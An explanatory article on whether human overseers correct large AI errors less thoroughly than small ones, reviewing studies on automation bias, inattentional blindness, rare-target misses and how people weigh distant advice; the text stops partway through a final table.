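# Are the largest AI errors the hardest for human overseers to correct?

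## What it means to correct an error, and how its size is measured

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks what an AI system produces and can change it, reject it or let it stand. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems in this way. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents that prescribe human oversight of public-sector algorithms or give guidance on it. Green uses the term narrowly, to mean human judgment at the moment an algorithm gives a specific prediction or decision, and it has the same meaning here. Contrary to what the policies assume, most of the research that Green reviewed suggests that people cannot do this reliably.

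*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) measured how much cardiologists changed an AI's estimates of the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber expels with each beat. The AI made these estimates from 1,740 ultrasound studies. A cardiologist then reviewed each study and could change the estimate by adjusting the outline that the AI had traced around the chamber. The median review took 54 seconds. The cardiologists changed the estimate in 63.2% of the studies, but by more than 5 percentage points in only 16.8%, and the average change was 2.79 points.

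Suppose the AI was off by 3 points for one patient and by 30 for another. Would the cardiologist correct the 30-point error as thoroughly as the 3-point one? The same question arises wherever people check an AI's work. A large error should be easier to see, but it also needs a larger correction, and an overseer (the person who reviews the output and can change it) may stop adjusting too early.

The trial cannot show whether the cardiologists' changes were corrections, because nobody knew the true ejection fractions. The closest thing to an outside standard was an earlier, independent reading by a cardiologist. The final answers differed from that reading by 6.29 points on average, more than twice as much as they differed from the AI's numbers. He et al. interpret this as anchoring, in which a number that people see before judging draws their judgment toward it.

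### Four ways to correct less

Some notation helps. Let *a* be the AI's output, *t* the correct answer and *f* the final answer after review. Then:

- the error is *e* = *a* − *t*, and its size is the distance between the two, in the units of the task;
- the residual error, which remains after review, is *r* = *f* − *t*;
- the correction fraction, the share of the error that the overseer removes, is *c* = 1 − *r*/*e*.

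If the AI answers 70, the truth is 50 and the overseer settles on 55, the error is 20, the residual is 5 and the correction fraction (*c*) is 0.75. The fraction is 1 when the error is fully corrected and 0 when the overseer keeps the AI's answer. It goes above 1 if the overseer overshoots the truth (an answer of 45 gives *c* = 1.25) and below 0 if the overseer makes the error larger (an answer of 75 gives *c* = −0.25). The weight of advice, a common measure in psychology, is similar, but it measures movement from the person's own first opinion and doesn't require a correct answer.

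The claim that people correct large errors less can now mean four different things:

- They notice a smaller share of the large errors, so the detection rate is lower.
- They take fewer units off a large error than off a small one.
- They take a smaller share off it, so the correction fraction is lower.
- They leave a larger residual behind.

Suppose the correct answer to two questions is 200. On the first, the AI answers 210 and the overseer changes this to 205, removing 5 units from an error of 10. On the second, the AI answers 300 and the overseer changes this to 260, removing 40 units from an error of 100. The overseer removed far more units from the large error but a smaller share of it, 40% compared with 50%. After correction, the large error was still 60 units, compared with 5 for the small one.

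These measures of amount differ in how demanding they are. If people remove fewer units from a large error than from a small one, they also remove a smaller share of it, and if they remove a smaller share, they leave a larger residual. Neither step works in reverse. People who remove half of every error will leave larger residuals on larger errors, so finding that pattern is weak evidence about overseers. The correction fraction is a better test of whether people handle large errors worse, though the residual may still matter most to whoever bears the consequences.

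None of these measures covers cases where the AI was right. When *e* = 0, the correction fraction is undefined, and any change the overseer makes introduces an error. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, the AI was right on 75% of trials and participants overrode it on 30.5%. They overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, which means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and about 39% of the wrong advice. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of good correction. Experiments that score advice only as right or wrong also provide no measure of error size unless the researchers add a scale.

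### The steps of a correction

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Monitoring works only if the relevant cues are available and the overseer detects and interprets them correctly. Intervening requires that the overseer is able to act and that the action is feasible at that moment. To correct a single wrong answer, the overseer must inspect the output, notice the error, decide to act, and make a big enough change.

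Each step in correcting an error can fail, and in a small study at Microsoft Research each one did. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve people an AI agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct figure. Several people looked mainly at the final result and paid little attention to the record of the agent's steps. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. On another task, a participant noticed that a list had five recipes instead of six and called that good enough. Twelve people are too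 few for reliable rates, but the study shows that people can notice an error without correcting it.

That separation gives a simple formula. Let *D*(*e*) be the chance that the overseer notices an error of size *e*, which covers both inspecting and noticing. Let *c*(*e*) be the average share that the overseer removes once they have noticed, counting a decision to leave the error alone as zero. With probability *D*(*e*) the residual is *e* × [1 − *c*(*e*)]. With probability 1 − *D*(*e*) the error goes unnoticed and all of *e* remains. Adding the two, each weighted by its probability, gives

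expected residual = *e* × [1 − *D*(*e*) × *c*(*e*)]

as long as nobody overshoots and nobody alters an answer without noticing anything wrong. The product *D*(*e*) × *c*(*e*) is the share of the error that review removes on average. The numbers below are invented, to show how the two parts can work against each other.

| Error size | Chance of noticing, *D* | Share removed once noticed, *c* | Average share removed, *D* × *c* | Expected residual |
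|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 76 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 28 |

In the top two rows, the overseer notices the large error far more often but then adjusts too little, and these effects cancel exactly, so review removes 24% of the error in both cases. A researcher who recorded only detection would conclude that people handle large errors better, while one who studied only people already aware of the error would conclude the opposite. In the bottom row, the overseer does better on the large error at both stages but still leaves nearly four times as much error as with the small one. For the remaining error to stay the same size, the uncorrected share has to halve every time the original error doubles. To reduce an error of 100 to 7.6, review would have to remove 92.4% of it on average.

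The share of errors corrected is the share noticed multiplied by the share of those repaired, so a weakness in either limits the total. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in the US food-assistance programme, where an AI notices errors and people repair them. In the base case, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and reviewers correct 80% of those errors, so together they repair 64% of detectable errors. Lowering either rate to 60% reduces the total to 48%. Where staff review only what the AI flags, 17 jurisdictions reach the simulation's target whichever rate is lowered.

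Real detection rates can be much lower than 80%. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked alongside several AI agents and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors in three experiments. At 12%, a person who corrected every error they detected would still leave 88% of the errors for someone or something else to catch.

The steps in the formula are probably less independent than they look. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions, found that participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. The extra work of correcting errors made people less willing to flag them. The experiment did not vary error size, but if large errors take more work to correct, people could be less likely to report them for the same reason. Noticing an error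 and adjusting the answer are also hard to separate when the answer is an estimate. A cardiologist who changes an ejection fraction by two points may not have spotted any particular mistake, and in such cases only the average share of the error removed can be measured.

Failures to notice or to act are often called automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, where a person adopts a wrong output. Deference, by contrast, means accepting the AI's answer because one cannot judge it or does not try to. An overseer with no usable evidence against an answer is deferring, and advice to be more vigilant will not help much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the AI Act's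 clause on automation bias, which requires overseers to stay aware that they may tend to over-rely on a system's output.

How often automation bias occurs and how much error it causes are, again, separate quantities. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common form of DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assisted assessments, about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. Half of these cases occurred under a ten-second countdown and half without one, so the countdown did not change the rate. But the experts' answers in these cases were on average 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and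 19.4 without it.

### Size, severity, conspicuousness and difficulty

An error's severity is how much harm it does if it isn't corrected, which doesn't always depend on its size. With the 25% threshold, an estimate of 24 when the true value is 26 is off by only 2 points but puts the sample on the wrong side, while an estimate of 90 when the true value is 40 is off by 50 points but leaves it on the right side. In the cardiology trial, the threshold was an ejection fraction of 35%, at which doctors consider implanting a defibrillator. Cardiologists changed 292 of the AI's estimates by more than 5 points, but only 22 of all their changes, large or small, moved an estimate across that threshold.

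An error's conspicuousness is how much it stands out to the overseer, given what is on the screen and what the overseer knows. Difficulty is a property of the case, and means how hard a person would find it to reach the right answer unaided. Both can easily vary independently of the error's size. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) programmed an on-screen calculator to give students wrong answers and recorded who overrode it or re-entered the sum. When the calculator added 15% to the right answer, 21% of its users showed suspicion on a subtraction (1994 − 1942) and 7% on a division (6,766 ÷ 12). The two errors were equal as percentages, but in units the division was off by 84 and the subtraction by 8, so students were more suspicious of the answer with the smaller error in units. LaCour and colleagues attributed the gap in suspicion to the division's greater difficulty.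 The choice of scale can therefore change the result when error sizes are compared across tasks.

In a further study the calculator added 120%, and suspicion rose to 61% on the subtraction and 15% on the division. An analysis across the studies found that the larger error made no significant difference by itself, but did when the problem was put in concrete words. For example, 114 is unremarkable as the answer to a bare subtraction but absurd as a grandmother's age, because it lies outside the plausible range, the set of answers that a person would accept as possible. The studies used small groups of students at different universities, so they don't rule out an effect of size alone. Still, this evidence suggests that much of the benefit of a larger error depends on whether the overseer knows something that the error contradicts.

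Difficulty is more likely than severity to mislead anyone interpreting field data. For example, overseers might remove 80% of any error on easy cases and 20% on hard ones, regardless of its size. If the AI makes 90 small and 10 large errors on easy cases, and 10 small and 90 large errors on hard ones, these overseers will remove an average of 74% of a small error and 26% of a large one. The data would show correction declining steeply with error size, although size has no effect. Severity can bias the data in the opposite direction if people look harder where more is at stake and the large errors happen to be the harmful ones.

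To separate the effect of an error's size from that of the case's difficulty, a study can vary size while holding the case fixed, or vary size and difficulty independently. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, used a design of this kind for a related question. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid money for the chance to use the tool. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as failures increased, but whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. The study measured willingness to use an AI rather than correction, but crossing error size with difficulty in the same way would separate their effects on correction too.

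Conspicuousness should be treated differently, because it is partly how an error's size affects whether people correct it. A 114-year-old grandmother, for example, is conspicuous because the error is large. Holding conspicuousness constant would remove some of the effect being studied, so it is more sensible to measure it and report it alongside size. Many studies of oversight record neither. Even *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which studied real decisions by call workers who saw miscalculated risk scores, includes an analysis that separates overestimates from underestimates but not large errors from small ones.

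## Why a conspicuous error can go unnoticed

Large errors are often easier to notice than small ones. During a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which software that highlights possible adenomas raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain came mainly from adenomas less than a centimetre across, probably because doctors were already finding most of the bigger ones.

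Size helps here because the doctors know what an adenoma looks like, expect to find some, and look where they grow. Someone checking an AI's work may not know what kind of mistake to look for, whether there is one, or where it would be.

Some of the studies below measure the detection rate. Others record how often people's final answer was right, which is a less direct measure of detection because it also depends on whether people acted on what they noticed.

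### Attention on something else

The best-known evidence that people can miss something large comes from *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013). In the study, 24 radiologists searched CT scans of the lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not see it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is on something else.

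This result is easy to overinterpret, because a radiologist who misses a gorilla while searching for nodules has still done the job. But researchers have also used more realistic objects. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identified five papers on the phenomenon in radiology, and in some of the studies the unexpected object was one a doctor would need to know about, such as a large breast mass.

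Whether people notice an unexpected object also seems to depend on how much it matters to their task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues, who showed people photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and asked whether it would be safe to drive there. Only 10% of people failed to report an unexpected child running toward the road, while more than half failed to report an unexpected adult or child standing beside it. The running child was directly relevant to whether driving was safe, but the photographs may have differed in other ways too.

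Overseers of AI are better placed than the radiologists who missed the gorilla, since finding errors is their job, but they still have to look for particular kinds of error. For example, an overseer might check that the totals in an AI's financial summary add up. If the AI has labelled figures in thousands as millions, every amount is 1,000 times too large, but the totals still add up. The check would catch a total that was off by one but miss the wrong label.

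### Rare errors

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the first experiments on it, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 1,000 images, that would mean missing 35 of 500 targets in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second, so the total number of misses falls even though the miss rate rises.

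There is more than one explanation for why people miss rare targets. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that people who rarely find a target seem to require more evidence before saying they see one, and they give up sooner on images that appear empty. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention. Its 60 participants searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

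Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners, and notes that researchers have struggled to reduce it. This matters in breast screening, where only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

People seem more likely to miss a target when its kind is rare, as well as when targets are rare overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players search baggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

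Rare targets are even easier to miss when they are vaguely defined. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for both specific objects and anything that belonged to a broad category. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific objects. The gap disappeared when the category targets were four times as common as the specific ones. Someone checking an AI's answer for anything wrong is also searching for a broad category, and errors are rare if the AI is good.

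None of these experiments varied the size of an error, but they suggest that an AI's large errors could have a lower detection rate than its small ones if they are both rarer and different in kind. An overseer who is used to correcting slightly wrong dates may not think to check whether a cited court case exists. But if the large errors are just bigger versions of the small ones, such as an estimate that is off by 50 instead of 5, the same check should reveal both.

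### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

In the experiments described so far, people searched without help. An overseer also sees the AI's answer, and a wrong answer gives them a reason to believe something false. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 means probably benign, and 4 and 5 mean suspicious or probably malignant. The first ten suggestions were all correct (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023), but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

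| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time. However, Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* points out that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI. Some of the drop could therefore be because the 12 mammograms were harder to read.

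These accuracy figures also don't measure the effect of error size, because they pool all 12 wrong suggestions. A suggestion one category away from the truth counts the same as one three categories away. The number of categories would itself be an imperfect measure of error size, because the steps on the scale are unequal. Moving from 1 to 2 leaves the finding benign, while moving from 3 to 4 usually means a biopsy instead of a follow-up scan.

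A later experiment did include readings without AI. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tracked the eyes of ten people as they read 60 mammograms, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, which *Radiology* published in July 2026. Where the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. But where the AI had marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39% of cases with the AI, up from 21% unaided.

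When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' eyes also rested on fewer points (0.44 per second, compared with 0.47 unaided) and for slightly less time on each. These differences are small next to a 32-point drop in detection. It seems likely that the readers often looked at the cancer but judged it differently because the AI had not marked it.

This kind of error can also be large without being conspicuous. When an AI misses a tumour, it leaves no mark on the screen, whether the tumour is 5 millimetres across or 50. A larger tumour is easier to see in the image itself, but the AI's output wouldn't prompt the overseer to look harder.

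### Seeing the problem and still following the AI

Radiologists distinguish between failing to see an abnormality and seeing it but misjudging what it is. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that misjudgment accounts for up to 74% of diagnostic errors in some types of imaging. A wrong AI suggestion could cause either problem, and two recent studies suggest that it often affects judgment.

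In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read the scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI's marks and once without. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. Without the AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the spot was not an aneurysm. With the AI's mark, they were certain in only 7 of 30. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 both times.

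In most cases where a false AI mark raised a reader's suspicion, the same reader had confidently dismissed that spot without the AI. The least experienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI, compared with 9 times without it. Overseers can also notice an error and let it stand. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a false mark for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm.

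Kim and colleagues did not vary how wrong the AI was, and a false mark of this kind has no obvious size. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used errors whose size can be measured. They gave 20 radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the chance of cancer. Each resident saw the right estimate for some cases and a wrong one for others. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, with a median of 41.

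Residents early in their training chose the right next step for the patient, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In the cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. So people may not correct an error even when the gap is 33 points or more, although a gap that large seems to be enough for those who know the field well. The study included no small errors for comparison, and the results don't separate a 33-point error from an 80-point one.

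Many of the residents could tell that something was wrong. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 out of 5 when it was right and 2 when it was wrong. But in 19.4% of the cases where the estimate was wrong and the resident still chose the right BI-RADS category, the resident followed the AI on what to do next and recommended the wrong care. This figure covers only cases with wrong estimates, so some of these mismatches may have been slips that would have happened anyway. It still suggests that asking overseers whether they spotted a problem will overstate how often they correct it.

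### How people rate obvious and excusable misses

If overseers responded to errors in proportion to how glaring they are, an inexcusable mistake should lower their opinion of an AI far more than an understandable one. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) tested something close to this. In the first experiment, 33 participants viewed sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks, with red highlights showing whom a simulated AI had detected, and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

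The average rating was 95.0 when the AI detected everyone, 66.2 when it missed people who were hard to see (for example, because they were far away or partly hidden), and 53.9 when it missed people in plain sight. Missing people who were hard to see therefore lowered the rating by 28.8 points, while missing people in plain sight lowered it by only another 12.3. This may be partly because the people who were hard to see were still fairly easy for a human to spot. But even when the missed people were barely visible, the average rating was only about 70.

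The length of a miss had a similar effect. Average ratings fell from 68.9 when the AI missed someone in two of the ten images to 55.5 when it missed someone in three, but did not differ significantly between three images and all ten (57.8).

The danger to the missed person affected ratings more. Among the excusable misses, ratings averaged 36.3 when the person was on the track just ahead of the train and 81.9 when the person was far away and off the track. Participants judged the AI largely by how severe the consequences would be, even though Müller had told them that it could not assess danger and that its only task was to detect people.

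Participants in the study gave ratings with the original image always next to the highlighted one. They didn't have to fix anything, so the study can't show whether people would correct an obvious miss more often than an excusable one. It does suggest that people's opinion of an AI is a poor guide to the size of its errors, since most of the drop in their opinion comes from the first noticeable mistake.

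### Where size could make a difference

The chance of noticing an error, *D*(*e*) in the earlier formula, can be split into two parts. Let *L* be the chance that the overseer pays attention to the evidence that would expose the error. Let *R*(*e*) be the chance that they recognise an error of size *e* once they do. Then

*D*(*e*) = *L* × *R*(*e*)

An error's size mainly affects *R*, the chance that an overseer who checks the relevant evidence recognizes the error. If the overseer checks that evidence 40% of the time, the detection rate *D* cannot exceed 40%, however large the error is. Making the error large enough to raise *R* from 50% to 100% would raise *D* only from 20% to 40%. The gorilla is an extreme case. Most of the radiologists who missed it had looked directly at it, but their attention was on nodules.

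The exception is an error that looks wrong in the output itself, because it can prompt the overseer to check. For such errors, *L* also rises with size. One example is the grandmother's age of 114 in the calculator study. The output alone doesn't reveal a missing mark on a mammogram, or an error in a risk estimate of 70% to a reader who cannot tell whether 30% would be more plausible. Whether large errors are easier to notice therefore depends heavily on how many of them are visible without a separate check, which varies by task.

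The imaging studies could have tested the effect of error size directly with a small change in design. Researchers could show different radiologists the same benign mammogram, with an AI suggestion that is one, two or three categories too high. They could then ask the radiologists both which category they chose and whether they believed the suggestion, to find out whether a larger error changed what they noticed or only which category they chose.

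## How people weigh advice that is far from their own opinion

An overseer who already has an answer in mind can compare it with the AI's. A doctor who would have put a patient's risk of cancer at 30% has some reason to doubt an AI that puts it at 70%, and more reason to doubt one that puts it at 95%. But the doctor could also conclude that the AI has detected something they missed. For about thirty years, psychologists have studied how people resolve such disagreements, at first mostly with advice from other people and more recently with advice from algorithms.

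Participants in these experiments can easily see the disagreement, so the experiments don't test whether people notice it. Researchers measure how far participants move toward the advice, which is enough to calculate the correction fraction and the residual error.

### From the weight of advice to the correction fraction

In psychologists' standard design, the judge–advisor system, a person (the judge) makes a first estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. For example, Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked people in what year the Suez Canal opened. Suppose someone guesses 1905, learns that an advisor said 1830, and settles on 1890. They have moved 15 of the 75 years between the two estimates, so their weight of advice, *w*, is 15/75 = 0.2. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 that they moved halfway to it, and 1 that they adopted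 it.

To connect the weight of advice to correction, let the overseer's first estimate be off by *u*, so that it equals *t* + *u*. As before, *t* is the correct answer and *e* is the AI's error, so the AI's answer is *t* + *e*. The final answer is a weighted average of the two:

*f* = (1 − *w*)(*t* + *u*) + *w*(*t* + *e*)

Subtracting *t* gives the residual error:

*r* = (1 − *w*)*u* + *we*

The correction fraction is 1 − *r*/*e*, which simplifies to

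*c* = (1 − *w*)(1 − *u*/*e*)

If the first estimate was exactly right, *u* is zero, and the formulas reduce to *r* = *we* and *c* = 1 − *w*. An overseer who puts less weight on the wrong answer therefore removes a larger share of its error. So if people put less weight on advice that is far from their own opinion, they should remove a larger share of large errors than of small ones.

In the table below, the truth and the overseer's first estimate are both 100. The weights are invented for illustration.

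| AI's answer | Error | Weight of advice | Final answer | Correction fraction | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20 | 0.4 | 108 | 0.6 | 8 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.3 | 130 | 0.7 | 30 |
| 500 | 400 | 0.15 | 160 | 0.85 | 60 |

This overseer gives the advice less weight as the error grows and removes 85% of the largest error, but the final answer is still 60 units off. To keep the remaining error at 8 units, the weight would have to fall in inverse proportion to the error, to 0.08 for an error of 100 and 0.02 for an error of 400. How well people handle large errors therefore depends on how quickly their weight of advice falls as the advice gets further from their own opinion.

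### Evidence that people discount distant advice

In one of Yaniv's studies, 48 people estimated the dates of 24 historical events. For each event, a computer picked one of 120 estimates from earlier participants to show as advice, choosing one that was near the person's own estimate, far from it, or in between. The participants earned a small bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average. Yaniv then divided the participants into two equal groups by the accuracy of their first estimates.

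| Group | Weight when advice was near (24 years away on average) | Intermediate (50 years) | Far (94 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The more knowledgeable group put about half as much weight on far advice as on near advice. The less knowledgeable group showed no clear trend. Multiplying the average weights by the average distances gives a rough estimate of how far people moved toward the advice. From the nearest advice to the farthest, the more knowledgeable group moved about 8, 14 and 16 years, and the less knowledgeable group moved about 11, 27 and 46 years. So even the group that discounted far advice moved further toward it than toward near advice.

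Much of the advice in that study was useful, since it came from real estimates. Yaniv's next study is closer to the case of a wrong AI, because half of the advice pointed away from the truth. The computer created the advice by adding a set number of years to each person's first estimate or subtracting them from it. The more knowledgeable people gave misleading advice a weight of 0.29 when it was near (15 to 20 years from their first estimate) and 0.18 when it was far (70 to 75 years). The less knowledgeable people gave it a weight of 0.34 at both distances. The misleading advice made both groups less accurate, moving the more knowledgeable people about 5 years in the wrong direction when it was near and 13 when it was far, and the less knowledgeable about 6 and 25.

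Yaniv suggests that when people who know a subject disagree strongly with an advisor, they tend to think "I guess the advisor is wrong", while people who don't know it tend to think "I guess I am wrong". This fits the earlier finding that advanced radiology residents chose the right next step despite wrong risk estimates, while junior residents often didn't.

Distrust also makes people less accurate when the advice is good. In the first of Yaniv's studies, which used randomly chosen advice, people gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, while the weight that would have brought their answers closest to the truth averaged 0.44. An overseer who discounts everything the AI produces will remove a large share of its errors but also spoil many of its correct answers.

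### Very close advice also gets little weight

Three distances are too few to show the shape of a curve. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reported six experiments with 344 people in total. The advice differed from a person's first estimate by 5% to 75%, and in the later experiments by up to 140% or 150%. Participants estimated the distances between European capitals, the calories in foods, or the dates of events in German history. They believed the advice came from earlier participants, but a computer generated it from their own first estimates.

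In all six experiments, people gave little weight to advice very close to their own estimate. The weight rose steeply with distance, peaked when the advice was about 64% away, and then declined slowly. The curve the researchers fitted to the combined data implies a weight of about 0.17 at a distance of 5%, 0.33 at 64% and 0.28 at 150%. The decline is less certain than the rise, because it was statistically significant in only three of the experiments and not in the combined data.

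People gave near advice little weight on average, mainly because many ignored it altogether. In the experiment on distances between capitals, participants kept their first estimate about 80% of the time when the advice was closest to it. Schultze and colleagues propose that people treat answers within some range of their own as practically the same. Someone who thinks two cities are 1,000 kilometres apart would then see little reason to change that estimate when an advisor says 1,050.

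Advice close to their own opinion made people more confident, even when they didn't change their answer. A slightly wrong answer from an AI could therefore leave an overseer's estimate almost unchanged but make them surer of it. This does no harm if the estimate is right, but if it is wrong in the same way as the AI's, the overseer would be less likely to check further.

Yaniv probably found a steady decline because the study grouped advice into categories. Even in the main study's near category, advice differed from people's own estimates by an average of 24 years. Advice that differed by only two or three years, which people mostly ignore, was either missing or averaged in with the rest. Schultze and colleagues ran two experiments to rule out other explanations. In one, some participants received advice at four fixed distances and others at many different distances. The other closely copied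 Yaniv's task and payments. The weights followed the same curve each time.

An overseer whose first estimate was right, and who followed the curve exactly, would remove about 83% of a 5% error, 67% of a 64% error and 72% of a 150% error. The remaining errors would be about 1%, 21% and 42% of the correct answer. The overseer would therefore remove the smallest share of the medium error, but the largest error would still leave the most uncorrected.

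### Whether extreme advice ever loses its pull

Yaniv's prediction came from social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland developed in the early 1960s to explain how messages change attitudes. The theory holds that people have a "latitude of acceptance", a range of positions they are willing to consider. A message moves them most when it differs moderately from their own view, but they reject it if it differs so much that it falls outside this range. The number of units people move should therefore rise with distance at first and then fall.

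Schultze and colleagues contrast this with a simpler stimulus-response model, in which a larger disagreement is a stronger stimulus to change one's mind. Under this model, people may become less sensitive as the disagreement grows, so each extra unit of distance shifts their opinion less than the one before. But more distant advice should never shift their opinion less in total than closer advice does.

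Both theories can predict that the weight of advice falls with distance, so the way to tell them apart is to measure how many units people move. Suppose the weight starts at 0.4 and falls by 0.1 for every 100 units of distance. A person would then move 30 units toward advice 100 away, 40 toward advice 200 away, 30 toward advice 300 away, and not at all toward advice 400 away. This is the rise and fall that social judgment theory predicts. Now suppose instead that the movement doubles whenever the distance quadruples. The person would move 30 units toward advice 100 away and 60 toward advice 400 away, as in the last two rows of the earlier table. The movement keeps growing with distance even though the weight halves from 0.3 to 0.15.

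The difference matters for oversight because an overseer whose first estimate is right ends up wrong by however far they move toward the AI's wrong answer. If social judgment theory is correct, a sufficiently absurd answer causes a smaller error than a moderately wrong one, whereas if the stimulus-response model is correct, a worse answer always causes a larger error, at least on average.

The six experiments support the stimulus-response model. On average, people shifted their opinions further when the advice was more distant, up to the most distant advice tested, and only one experiment clearly showed the increase slowing down. Yaniv's results fit this pattern once the weights are converted into years.

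This evidence covers only advice that was at least somewhat believable. The distances tested stopped at 150%, while an AI that confuses thousands with millions is off by a factor of 1,000. To avoid implausible advice in the experiment on capitals, the program replaced any advice below 25 kilometres or above 7,500, and the researchers left those trials out of the analysis. People might reject implausible advice outright, so they could still move less towards advice when it is far enough away to be implausible.

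### Why distrusting distant advice can be rational

Discounting advice that is far from one's own opinion can be a rational inference rather than a bias. Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010), in *Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is*, show that this can happen when people know their own competence better than the advisor's, because the disagreement is then evidence about the advisor as well as about the answer.

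A simple invented example illustrates the logic. Suppose your own estimates are typically off by about 10 units, and you know this. Your advisor is either as good as you or very poor, with a typical error of 100 units, and you consider both equally likely. If you knew that the advisor was good, you should give the advice a weight of 0.5. If you knew that the advisor was poor, the right weight would be about 0.01. Assuming that errors follow a normal distribution and that yours are independent of the advisor's, the best weight depends on the disagreement as follows:

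| Distance of the advice | Chance that the advisor is good | Best weight | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 0.43 | 4.3 |
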